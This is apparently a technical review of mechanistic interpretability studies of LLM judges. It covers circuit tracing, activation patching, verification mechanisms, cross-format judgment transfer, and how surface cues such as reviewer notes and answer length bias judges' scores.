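Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B already routes information to the last position around layer 13 and writes the rating with late MLP layers, so Vasava and Jiang infer that fine-tuning did not create this route. In their account, fine-tuning suppressed the early MLP layers' effect on the last position and made the rating readable two layers earlier.

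The comparison is confounded because the analysis kept only the pairs on which each model's own rating changed. The two sets of averages therefore come from different summaries, with 1,927 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 1,361 for Themis. These counts also seem inconsistent with the claim that Themis is much more sensitive to errors than Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B changed its rating on about 39% of pairs, while Themis changed its rating on only 28% if both models started with 4,800 pairs. There was no matching test of Mistral-7B, so the two changes may be specific to Themis.

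### Finding the defect or matching a pattern

Vasava and Jiang's traces don't settle whether the judges follow a structured procedure, as they conclude, or an ad hoc shortcut, because a shortcut could involve the same steps. Whenever changing one word alters a model's rating, the model has to represent that word at the word's position, carry information to the last position by attention, and produce a digit there. A judge that lowers the rating for any unlikely name would do all of this without using the article.

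The harsher ratings for swapped names and reversed statements are some evidence that the judges distinguish serious errors from minor ones. But these edits may also produce less likely sentences than a wrong tense does.

A better test would change the article as well as the summary. In the bridge example, the experimenter could write "Lopez" or "Chen" in each, giving four combinations. A judge that compares the texts should lower the rating for both mismatches, including a summary that names Lopez when the article names Chen. If the judge is instead reacting to the low probability it assigns to "Chen", it would lower the rating even when both texts name Chen.

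A judge could also pass this test by superficial matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) used patching to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to cite a document, and found that the decision relies heavily on whether the same entities appear in the document and the question. A judge that worked similarly would catch "Chen" if the name never appeared in the article, but might miss the error if the article mentioned Chen as the engineer who designed the bridge.

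Work on code also suggests that models may detect anomalies without assessing correctness. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) decomposed a model's activations into features and looked for ones that predict whether its code is right. A feature for incorrect code reached an F1 of 0.821, but one for correct code reached only 0.504. The paper describes the features as anomaly detectors. Such a detector could catch a misspelled word in a summary but miss a wrong name that looks plausible.

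### The errors that left the rating unchanged

The traces cover only pairs in which the judge's expected rating changed by at least 0.05. About 50 to 70% of adequacy pairs and 25 to 40% of readability pairs met this requirement, so the traces leave out up to about half of the factual errors and most of the readability errors. A judge grading factual accuracy may be right to ignore a misspelling, but ignoring a swapped name is a failure. Vasava and Jiang acknowledge as a limitation that they studied only cases where the judge detects the change.

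Even that description is too favorable, because the filter is based on the size of the rating change, regardless of direction. So it also keeps pairs in which the error raised the rating, and these are counted like successful detections in the normalized effect.

When a judge misses "Chen", it may not have compared the name with the article, or the result of the comparison may not have reached the last position. Tracing only the errors a judge detects can't show which of these happened. The components that explain a model's successes may not also explain its failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that researchers had found to account for a behaviour. Most preserved the model's correct behaviour but did not adequately reproduce its errors.

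Vasava and Jiang also list narrower limits. They used English summaries, with one prompt per judge and one error per summary. GPT-4o wrote all the errors, so its style could affect the ratings.

### Computing a sum without using it to check

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct example of checking by pattern, using arithmetic. The researchers gave four small language models a word problem with a worked solution and had them label the solution valid or invalid. A correct solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13 and conclude that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers changed the sum, the final answer, or both to the same wrong number.

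The table shows how often each model labelled both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart properly, in percent.

| Model | Wrong sum | Wrong final answer | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

All four models predicted the correct sum every time when given the equation, yet the models usually accepted a solution with 16 in both places. They seem to check whether the two numbers agree, not whether either is right.

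Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this behaviour with a form of patching that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection. Less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' preference between the two labels. They include what the paper calls consistency heads, which attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when the two match.

To test these heads, they ran each model on solutions with the same wrong number in both places and replaced the heads' attention patterns with patterns from solutions where only the sum was wrong. Patching six heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B greatly improved its accuracy, and patching two to six heads helped the other models. However, they also multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, which made the patch stronger than a plain replacement. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so no ordinary prompt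 could have produced the patched values, and Grant and colleagues' warning about unnatural activations applies.

The models may miss these errors because they compute the correct sum too late. The consistency check happens in the lower and middle layers, but in most of the models a linear probe could read the correct sum only in the upper layers. By the time a model has computed the correct sum, 13, it has already compared 16 with 16. Phi-3 Mini fits this explanation: it was the only model with substantial probe accuracy in the middle layers, and it was also the best at catching matching errors.

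Bertolazzi and colleagues then made the result computed in later layers available to earlier ones. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they took the residual stream after layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added it at layer 1 to the position of the second digit. At the first digit, the model is predicting the next token, so the copied vector presumably contains the correct second digit, 3, which the model can then compare with the 6 in the text. Accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 points, and accuracy when only the sum was wrong fell only slightly. The method also produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 Mini, but not in Llama 3.2.

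This is strong evidence that the models had the information they needed but did not use it for the check. However, the task is narrow, with single-digit additions and models of at most 3.8 billion parameters. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built their circuits from pairs that the models had labelled correctly, so, as with the summaries, that step excluded errors the models missed. They later tested the resulting explanation on missed errors.

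Related work finds similar unused information in longer tasks. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, decoded both the model's answer and the correct one when models added three-digit numbers, even when the model's answer was wrong. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found activations that predict mistakes in written reasoning, but four kinds of intervention failed to use them to correct the mistakes.

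### Checking against the prompt or against knowledge

A judge can check a name against the article in its prompt, but it has to check an explanation of why ice floats against what it learned in training. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these context-based and prior-based verification. They studied the context-based kind in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model they trained to combine given numbers into a target number. After each attempt, the model writes whether the result works.

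They found 33 attention heads that attend to the target in the prompt, mostly in the first half of the network. Switching off three of them, all in layer 17, made the model reject correct solutions in nearly all of 300 test cases and keep searching. It also sharply reduced the activity of late MLP vectors associated with words such as "success". The order is the same as in Themis, where attention makes the comparison and late MLP layers express the outcome. The untuned Qwen model also depended on the 33 heads, but switching off the three had less effect, so here too training seems to have sharpened an existing mechanism. All 300 cases were correct solutions, so the test shows that the heads help the model recognise a match, and the model may register an error only as the absence of a match.

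Prior-based checking works better in larger models than one might expect from the arithmetic results, but is still lenient. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. The model was less biased towards acceptance when the experimenters supplied a wrong answer.

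Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which almost abolished the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored clean activations at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 of 62 recovered all of the lost ability. Restoring the line break after the answer recovered 74% at layer 30, and restoring the last prompt position recovered all of it at layer 35. The evaluation thus moves from the answer towards the verdict in later layers, and part of it is already present at the line break, which comes before the instruction to check the answer.

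Removing the activation at the line break alone had no effect. Removing it together with the activation at the answer's last token did more damage than removing the last token's activation alone, so the two positions seem to hold partly redundant information. Probes could also predict the verdict from later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect.

Models can also respond to doubt without being able to express it at the right moment. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models state their confidence during step-by-step reasoning. Their stated confidence barely separated mistaken steps from correct ones (0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is guessing). Inserting a confidence of 10% rather than 95% at a mistaken step raised the rate of later corrections by 3.7 to 22.5 points. Inserting doubt at correct steps lowered the share of problems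 solved by up to 22.8 points.

Planted errors may differ from the errors models make naturally. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on school mathematics problems. In 55 to 78% of cases, the written reasoning stayed wrong but the final answer was right. When the models' own reasoning went wrong on the original problems, the final answer was right only 7 to 11% of the time. One likely reason is that mistakes are often planted in problems the model can solve, while a natural mistake is a sign that it can't. The errors planted in Vasava and Jiang's summaries are also isolated edits to otherwise sound text, so a judge may process them differently from errors made by a writer who misunderstood the article.

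## Circuits shared across tasks and rating formats

Vasava and Jiang's judges always answered with a digit from 1 to 5, but people also ask judges for labels such as "Yes" or "No". The same model can give inconsistent answers in the two formats. *Judge Circuits* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-12B rates two sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar.

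These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since 3 is the midpoint of the scale and the prompt doesn't specify how alike two sentences must be to count as similar. *TrustJudge* reports a clearer inconsistency, in which an answer with a lower score sometimes beats a higher-scoring one in a direct comparison.

Feldhus and colleagues argue that the model forms the same assessment of the sentences whether the prompt asks for a digit or a word, but that the step converting this assessment into an answer is fragile. If they are right, comparisons of judges across formats partly measure the conversion, and developers could repair it without changing the assessment.

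### Scoring every connection at once

Feldhus and colleagues treat the model as a network of attention heads and MLP layers, connected wherever one component's output can reach another's input. Activation patching can measure how much a connection matters, and an automated method called ACDC uses it to find and prune connections with little effect. This requires a separate run for each connection, and Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidates on the grammar task alone.

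Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching. This method scores all the connections using two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024). Syed and colleagues found that the method identified circuits better than ACDC, which surprised them because it only approximates what ACDC measures.

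The procedure starts with two prompts that share a template and have the same number of tokens but should get opposite ratings. In the similarity task, one prompt contains a pair of sentences that humans rated at least 4, and the other contains a pair rated 2 or lower. The experimenters label one prompt clean and the other corrupt, run the model on both, and save every component's output. On the corrupt run, they also calculate the gradient, which is how fast the expected rating changes with each entry of each component's input.

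If S is the output of the sending component and g is the gradient at the receiving component, the connection's score is

score = m × (S_clean − S_corrupt) · g

The multiplier m is 1 if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower one. Feldhus and colleagues need it because the clean text is the better one in only half of their pairs. Without m, the scores from the two halves would tend to cancel.

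Suppose S is (2, 1) in the clean run and (0.5, 2) in the corrupt run, g is (0.4, 0.1), and the clean prompt has the higher rating. The score is 1.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so restoring the connection should raise the expected rating by about half a point. When a connection links two positions, an attention head carries the information, and the formula also multiplies by the head's attention weight on the earlier position. With the same vectors and a weight of 0.3, the score would be 0.15. The experimenters combine the scores from all pairs, rank the connections by absolute score, and keep a chosen number, such as the top 200.

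*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) introduced the position-aware version, which scores each connection separately at each position. A ranking based on sums would place a connection that scores 0.05 at each of twenty words above one that scores 0.5 at a single word. It would place last a connection that scores 0.5 at one word and −0.5 at another, because the scores cancel, even though the connection matters at both words. In GPT-2 small, such cancellation changed 17% of the connections in the top 1%, compared with 4% from using different samples of the data.

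The score is only an estimate, because a gradient describes small changes and swapping one text's activations for another's is a large change. For links between positions, Feldhus and colleagues' formula also holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out changes in where a head attends. Haklay and colleagues score those changes too. The consistency heads in Bertolazzi and colleagues' arithmetic study worked through such changes.

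The two texts in a pair also differ from each other far more than Vasava and Jiang's summaries did, which were identical except for one planted error. A connection can score highly on a single pair because it carries information about the topic or wording. Averaging over 100 to 500 pairs should remove most of these effects, but not the effect of a surface cue that varies with quality across the dataset.

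### A shared core and its formatters

Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in Gemma-3 (12B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) and Llama-3.1 (8B). The models rated five things from 1 to 5: the grammar of a sentence (CoLA), whether one statement follows from another (MNLI), the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), the helpfulness of an answer (RewardBench) and the positivity of a customer review (Yelp). For each task, the researchers traced a second circuit on a prompt that asks for a label instead of a rating. The labels are "Yes" and "No", except in MNLI, where the model chooses among entailment, neutral and contradiction.

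They call the connections shared by both circuits the Latent Evaluator, and the connections found in only one circuit the Task Formatter for that format. If the rating circuit contains connections a, b, c and d and the yes/no circuit contains a, b and e, then a and b form the evaluator, c and d form the rating formatter, and e is the yes/no formatter.

These names are stronger than the definition supports. The intersection includes any step that both prompts need, including reading the words and carrying an answer to the last position. A component can also belong to both circuits while writing different information in each.

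Circuits for different tasks overlap well above chance. Across six pairs of tasks in Gemma-3-12B, 16 to 42% of the top-200 connections found in either circuit were in both, compared with at most 7% for random selections. If both lists have 200 entries, that is 55 to 118 shared connections per pair. Components overlapped more than connections did, with 61% overlap between the grammar and MNLI circuits.

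To test whether a circuit is enough to produce the rating, they ran the corrupt prompt, restored the clean activations at the highest-ranked connections, and measured how much of the gap in expected rating this closed. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, the median share closed reached at least 0.87 with 200 connections or fewer. Restoring random connections closed almost none of the gap. In the four exceptions, the median share was about zero for Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, 0.82 for Llama on MNLI, and at most 0.40 for Llama on Yelp.

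On RewardBench, Gemma-3-27B recovered the whole gap with just five connections, which Feldhus and colleagues describe as lying in deep layers. A few connections can therefore carry the rating, but high recovery doesn't show where the model did the evaluation. Restoring a nearly finished rating just before the output would have the same effect wherever the model had worked it out.

If the model assesses first and formats later, the circuits for the two formats should separate only near the output. The similarity task fits this prediction. Through the middle layers, its rating circuit overlaps with its yes/no circuit about as much as with the rating circuits for other tasks. In the final layers, it overlaps least with the yes/no circuit.

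The attention heads in Gemma-3-12B fit the idea of a shared circuit less well. On the grammar task, the only heads common to both formats are in layers 45, 46 and 47, the last three in the model, where they mainly forward information to the final position. Eight of the nine heads in the rating formatter are in layers 6 to 26, and several of them gather information from the sentence. The two formats therefore appear to use different heads to gather information and the same late heads to forward it.

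The labels also depend on the task, since four heads that belong to the rating formatter for grammar belong to the evaluator for similarity. Feldhus and colleagues also analysed the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that approximate a layer's computation with features a person can try to interpret. From layer 25 onwards, they found features that are active on every rating prompt and seem to signal that a number comes next. Preparation for the rating format therefore begins about halfway through the model, in the same layers as the supposedly format-free evaluator. The evaluator's MLP layers could still assess the text, since many of them operate on its words.

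### Removing the core

If the Latent Evaluator is specific to judging, removing it should destroy the model's ratings but leave its knowledge intact. An earlier version of *Judge Circuits* reported almost no loss of knowledge in four of the five models. For Llama, however, part of this test removed nothing, because it targeted attention heads and Llama's evaluator contained none.

The current version makes a weaker claim and adds a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP layers. Outside Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator did less damage than random removal on all but one test in the main comparison. It can still do a lot of damage, as a separate test of factual recall shows. The models completed 300 sentences such as "The capital of X is". The table gives the percentage they completed correctly, with the standard deviation over three random removals.

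| Model | Components removed | Intact | Evaluator removed | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP layers | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP layers | 62.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 ± 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP layers | 60.3 | 49.7 | 62.9 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP layers | 62.3 | 54.0 | 53.9 ± 16.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP layers | 59.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 ± 3.6 |

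Removing the evaluator reduced recall in every model, by between 8 and 57 points. Recall almost vanished in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, but Feldhus and colleagues point out that random removal was about as harmful there. This suggests that neither model can function without eight or nine MLP layers, whichever ones they are, so the test can't show whether the evaluator in these models is specialised. In both Gemma models, removing the evaluator hurt recall more than random removal did.

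The random control is also a lenient standard if the random sets can include the earliest layers, because all later layers depend on them. The standard deviations for Llama and Qwen2.5-14B may be large because the damage varied greatly with the layers drawn.

Feldhus and colleagues used different ablations to test judgment and knowledge. For judgment, they replaced the evaluator's connections one by one with their values from the corrupt prompt. On every rating task they tested, the ratings held until enough connections had been replaced, then collapsed. But the corrupt prompt contains a text that deserves the opposite rating, so importing its activations should shift the rating even if the components only carry information about the text. For the knowledge tests, they set whole components to zero. A fair comparison would apply the same ablation to judgment and knowledge, with random controls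 for both.

In Gemma-3-12B, removing only the three shared attention heads lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 79% to 63% in clinical knowledge, from 47% to 29% in abstract algebra and from 52% to 38% in physics. Removing three random heads had almost no effect. Factual recall stayed at 60%, and accuracy on two sets of yes/no and true/false questions fell by at most 2.5 points. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions involve evaluating the options. But these heads forward information to the final position, so they might only be passing along the choice.

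Feldhus and colleagues also traced circuits for two tasks that require factual knowledge and measured how much of the evaluator these circuits contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, contained 76 to 90% of the evaluator's components, compared with about 5% by chance. They infer that answering such questions also involves evaluation. A simpler explanation is that the shared core helps the model answer many kinds of questions, including those that ask for a judgment.

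### A direction that raises the rating

Feldhus and colleagues describe the judgment in this core as one-dimensional, meaning it varies along a single direction. To find the direction, they averaged the difference between activations on the better and worse texts over one task's pairs, at each site in the evaluator. They then added these average vectors to the model's activations while it rated texts from another task. At double strength, vectors from the grammar task raised Qwen2.5-7B's average expected rating on MNLI from 2.75 to 4.94, and Llama's from 3.32 to 4.98.

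In Gemma-3-12B, the vectors from MNLI raised the average similarity rating from 3.44 to 4.61, whereas ten sets of random vectors of the same length lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. The effect therefore depends on the vectors' direction as well as their length.

The vectors raised the ratings of good and bad texts alike. In Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of the ratings on MNLI fell from 1.53 to 0.05, with nearly every text rated close to 5. A direction that represents either "this text is good" or "output a high digit" would have this effect. Every successful transfer was from one 1-to-5 prompt to another, so the transfers can't distinguish between these two explanations.

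Feldhus and colleagues took the vectors from yes/no prompts and added them to rating prompts for similarity, but the transfer failed in all five models. The average expected rating changed by −0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.66 in Gemma-3-12B, −0.01 in Gemma-3-27B, 0.07 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.43 in Llama. They call these shifts negligible, though those in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B are sizeable and in the wrong direction.

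They also looked for the direction inside a single attention head of Gemma-3-12B, using Boundless DAS. This method learns a rotation of the head's activations so that copying one rotated coordinate from the clean run into the corrupt run reproduces the clean run's rating. At double strength, the learned coordinate lowered average expected ratings by 0.42 and 0.49 points in two transfers between tasks, while random rotations changed them by less than 0.01. When they repeated the test between formats, the learned coordinate had almost no effect.

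Reading out this coordinate gives a score without training on human labels. On RewardBench, it correlated with the labels slightly better than the most likely rating did in four of the five models, by 0.003 to 0.022, and about as well as a supervised probe. But the expected rating beat the coordinate in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, with both exceptions in Llama. The coordinate is therefore more useful as evidence about the model's computation than as a way to improve scores.

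### Moving a judgment between formats

Feldhus and colleagues' most direct test copies activations between formats. They run a rating prompt whose text the model rates above 4 and save the activations of the evaluator's components. Then they run a yes/no prompt containing a poor text and replace the same components' activations with the saved ones. If those components encode a judgment that doesn't depend on the format, the model should now answer "Yes" (or "Entailment" in MNLI). The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped. Asterisks mark results based on 26 pairs or fewer.

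| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

The transfer flipped more than 90% of verdicts in six of the 24 combinations, and four of those are in Qwen2.5-7B. In eleven combinations it flipped fewer than 10%.

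The result for Qwen2.5-7B is strong evidence that these components influence the verdict in both formats, but weaker evidence that they encode a judgment. Some of them process the words of the text being judged, so the copied activations may carry the content of the good text, which later layers then evaluate. All of the reported transfers also copy a favourable judgment, so they do not rule out the possibility that any activations from a rating prompt push the model towards "Yes". Copying activations from a rating prompt with a poor text would test this, because the verdict should then stay at "No".

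Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. They argue that the evaluator passes on its judgment in every case, but some formatters don't convert the transferred pattern into a different verdict when several labels compete. In Gemma-3-27B, a logit-lens reading of the late layers gives the strongest MNLI label only 2.7 times the probability of the weakest. On similarity, where the transfer works, the ratio is about 19.

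The other results don't follow this pattern closely. Qwen2.5-7B flipped 99% of its MNLI verdicts even though MNLI has three labels. Of the 19 combinations with only "Yes" and "No" as labels, seven had flip rates below 10%, including similarity in Qwen2.5-14B.

Feldhus and colleagues also argue that formatters become more selective as models grow, citing flip rates on Yelp and RewardBench that fall with size. The rates do fall in the two Qwen models. In Gemma-3, however, the rate on Yelp rose from 0.0 to 1.1%, and the fall on RewardBench, from 7.7 to 5.3%, comes from very few pairs.

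They acknowledge another explanation, that the evaluator's activations are themselves specific to a format. The model would then use many of the same components for both prompts but represent its assessment differently in each. They consider this less likely because steering works across tasks at the same components and the late layers have a similar geometry in both formats. But the steering worked only between rating prompts, so it can't show that a judgment has the same form in a yes/no prompt.

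The failure to steer rating prompts with vectors from yes/no prompts is evidence for a format-specific evaluator. The rating formatter was working in that experiment, since it responded to vectors from other rating tasks. If yes/no prompts produced the same judgment direction, adding it should have raised the ratings. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the single-head test's failure across formats to a missing steerable direction.

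Transferring whole activation patterns from yes/no to rating prompts gave similar results. The average expected rating rose by more than 0.2 in only five of 24 combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, where transfer in the other direction had worked well, this transfer changed at most 6.4% of low ratings to a 4 or 5, and ratings for grammar fell from 2.29 to 1.65.

Competition among the digits 1 to 5 doesn't explain why the transfer had so little effect. Feldhus and colleagues had predicted that few ratings would flip because the injected judgment would spread over those five digits. But an even spread of probability would bring the expected rating to 3, and most of the averages started below 2.5 and stayed there.

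Misaligned positions between the prompts could also cause these failures. For similarity, the question in the rating prompt is longer than the one in the yes/no prompt. The experimenters count positions from the end of the prompt when tracing circuits. If they also did so when copying activations between formats, activations from one word could be copied onto a different word, and the transfer could fail even if both formats shared an evaluator.

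The two sentences that got a 3 and a "No" suggest a more direct test. An experimenter could collect many such pairs and read the judgment coordinate in both runs. If the readings agree but the answers conflict, the fault lies in converting the judgment into an answer. This would extend the method to borderline texts, where format matters most. Feldhus and colleagues derived their circuits from clear cases. They traced similarity only on pairs with human ratings of at least 4 or at most 2, and they left out neutral MNLI pairs and reviews with two to four stars.

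### Several circuits for one behaviour

Comparing circuits is informative only if the tracing method would find roughly the same circuit if run again. Suppose two attention heads each carry a complete copy of the judgment, and the rating depends on whichever signal is stronger. Restoring either head's connection recovers the full rating, so two circuits with no overlap both pass the test. If the method happens to pick one head for ratings and the other for yes/no answers, the two formats will appear to share no evaluator, even though the model uses the same two heads for both.

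Researchers call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found it in every kind of explanation tested. Different circuits could reproduce one behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and one algorithm could match different parts of a network's activations. The recovery scores used to measure success can also be unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) for the points that these scores are sensitive to how researchers ablate the model and that averages can hide failures on individual inputs.

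Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits are not sufficient evidence of different mechanisms. In five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted 75 circuits for one task, copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

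Where the circuits in *Judge Circuits* differ between two formats, the model may still use one mechanism for both, so some connections assigned to a formatter may be interchangeable with connections in the evaluator. A high recovery score also doesn't make a circuit the only explanation of the rating.

A circuit's score can also be too high because the test keeps connections outside the circuit. If a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but not the one from A to head C, a strict test keeps only the first. Many studies keep all of A's outgoing connections, which inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments. Feldhus and colleagues restore activations at the positions each connection specifies, but their description doesn't make clear whether the restored signal reaches only the chosen receiver.

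As one of several checks for non-identifiability, they traced each circuit on two random halves of the data. Among the top 100 connections, the overlap between halves ranged from 44 to 76% across tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 29 to 59% in Gemma-3-27B. They attribute the lower figures to redundant pathways in the larger model. Noisy scores could also reduce the overlap, though the halves agreed more closely on components than on connections.

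Rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as using different data. Renaming the prompt's fields, for example from "Sentence" to "Input", lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. On the similarity task in Qwen2.5-7B, this left an overlap of 18% among the top 50 connections, about as low as between different tasks. So some of the differences between rating and yes/no circuits probably come from the wording around the question.

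As another check, the researchers calculated the scores with a different rule for passing them backwards through the network. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the resulting circuits shared an average of 42% of their connections and 54% of their components with the originals, far more than expected by chance. But the two methods are otherwise the same, including the prompts and the list of candidate connections.

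ACDC is a more independent check because it tests each connection with its own run. Feldhus and colleagues had enough compute to do this for only ten pairs from MNLI. The overlap with their own circuits was 3% of connections in Qwen2.5-7B and 2% in Gemma-3-12B, or roughly 8 to 12 shared connections if both lists contain 200. That is about ten times the chance level, but almost all the connections still differ. The overlap in components was higher, at 16% and 31%. Redundancy could explain the gap, since ACDC can prune one of two equivalent paths. In that case, a list of connections would also be weak evidence of which ones the model needs.

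Feldhus and colleagues also report that the evaluator is stable when they change the number of connections they keep, because every component found with a smaller limit remains with a larger one. Their method guarantees this. A ranking's top 50 connections are always among its top 100, so raising the limit can't remove anything from the intersection of two rankings. In Gemma-3-12B, the evaluator for grammar grew from 28 components at a limit of 50 to 177 at a limit of 1,000, and the definition doesn't determine which size is right.

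Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most of the repeated extractions, and testing each circuit on the other conditions. An experimenter could run a judge on rating prompts with only the connections from its yes/no circuit. If its ratings changed little, the two formats would share a mechanism even if their circuits looked different.

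## Interventions on position, length and other biases

Biases are an easier target for interpretability than quality is, because researchers can add a surface cue to an answer, leave everything else unchanged, and know that the score should stay the same. If the score changes, they can look for the activations that changed with it and try to reverse that change inside the judge. They have tried this with notes about reviewers and authors, with the order and length of answers, and with judges' preference for their own writing. These edits usually shift the bias, but there is much less evidence that they improve the judgments.

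### Seven cues and the scores they change

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and had a pool of six models answer them. For each of seven surface cues, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer. Four of the cues are fixed lines placed before or after the answer. For the other three, a language model reworded the text or inserted citations. The table shows how each cue changed the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave, which was 5.84 without any cue.

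| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions ("bandwagon") | Most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Most disliked it | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | A plausible reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" tags | −0.79 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shortened wording | −0.60 |
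| Revision | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | Raw, unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Source model | "GPT-4:" | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly words | +0.17 | Emotional words | −0.07 |

Some effects depended heavily on the subject. The unfavourable reviewer note lowered scores by 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA but by 1.03 on the medical questions of PubMedQA. The note about an extremist author lowered scores by about 2 points on the two benchmarks about social situations and by less than 0.8 on each of the others.

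The claim of careful revision, like the reviewer note, is a stray line at the end of the answer, but it raised average scores on all nine benchmarks. The judge therefore doesn't penalise all added commentary, which helps narrow down why the ice answer lost two points. The content of the reviewer notes also matters, since the unfavourable note lowered the score by 1.1 points more than the favourable one.

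Unfavourable cues lowered the scores from all seven judges in the study, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason first made almost no difference under the default strict grading instructions (0.35 with reasoning, 0.36 without). Xu and colleagues report small average gains of 0.02 to 0.24 points from favourable cues, but these averages leave out the two cues whose favourable versions lowered scores. With all seven cues and the full set of questions, the average gain for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.07.

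Xu and colleagues tested whether a poor reception is a legitimate reason to lower a score. Three graduate students compared answers with and without the unfavourable additions, using 250 pairs for each of four cues. Their average overall ratings were between 2.96 and 2.99 on a scale where 3 means equal quality. But the students could see that the answer itself was the same in both versions, whereas the judge was given only one version. The judge may also not have been given the question, since the printed prompt templates have a slot only for the answer, although the formal description of the judge's input includes both. Without the question, a judge would have more reason to rely on other people's opinions.

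### Estimating a bias direction

Xu and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, after every layer, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. For each answer, they subtracted the clean activations from the activations with the cue:

Δh = h(with cue) − h(clean)

They kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction.

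They then reduced these shifts to a single direction by taking their average, their geometric median (which is less sensitive to outliers) or their first principal component. For three other methods, they fitted a boundary between clean activations and activations with an unfavourable cue, and used the direction perpendicular to it. For these methods, they narrowed the sample again, keeping only activations further from the clean average than 90% of clean ones. Finally, they scaled every direction to length 1.

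In an invented example with two entries per activation, three pairs have shifts of (2, −3), (3, −4) and (4, −5). The average shift is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the bias direction is v = (0.6, −0.8).

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, methods of the same type produced nearly identical directions, with cosines of at least 0.91 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Cosines between methods of different types were 0.55 to 0.65, which is far above chance but corresponds to an angle of 49 to 57 degrees. Xu and colleagues describe the two types as converging on a common axis without sharing a training signal, but both types use some of the same data, since they start from the pairs with large score changes.

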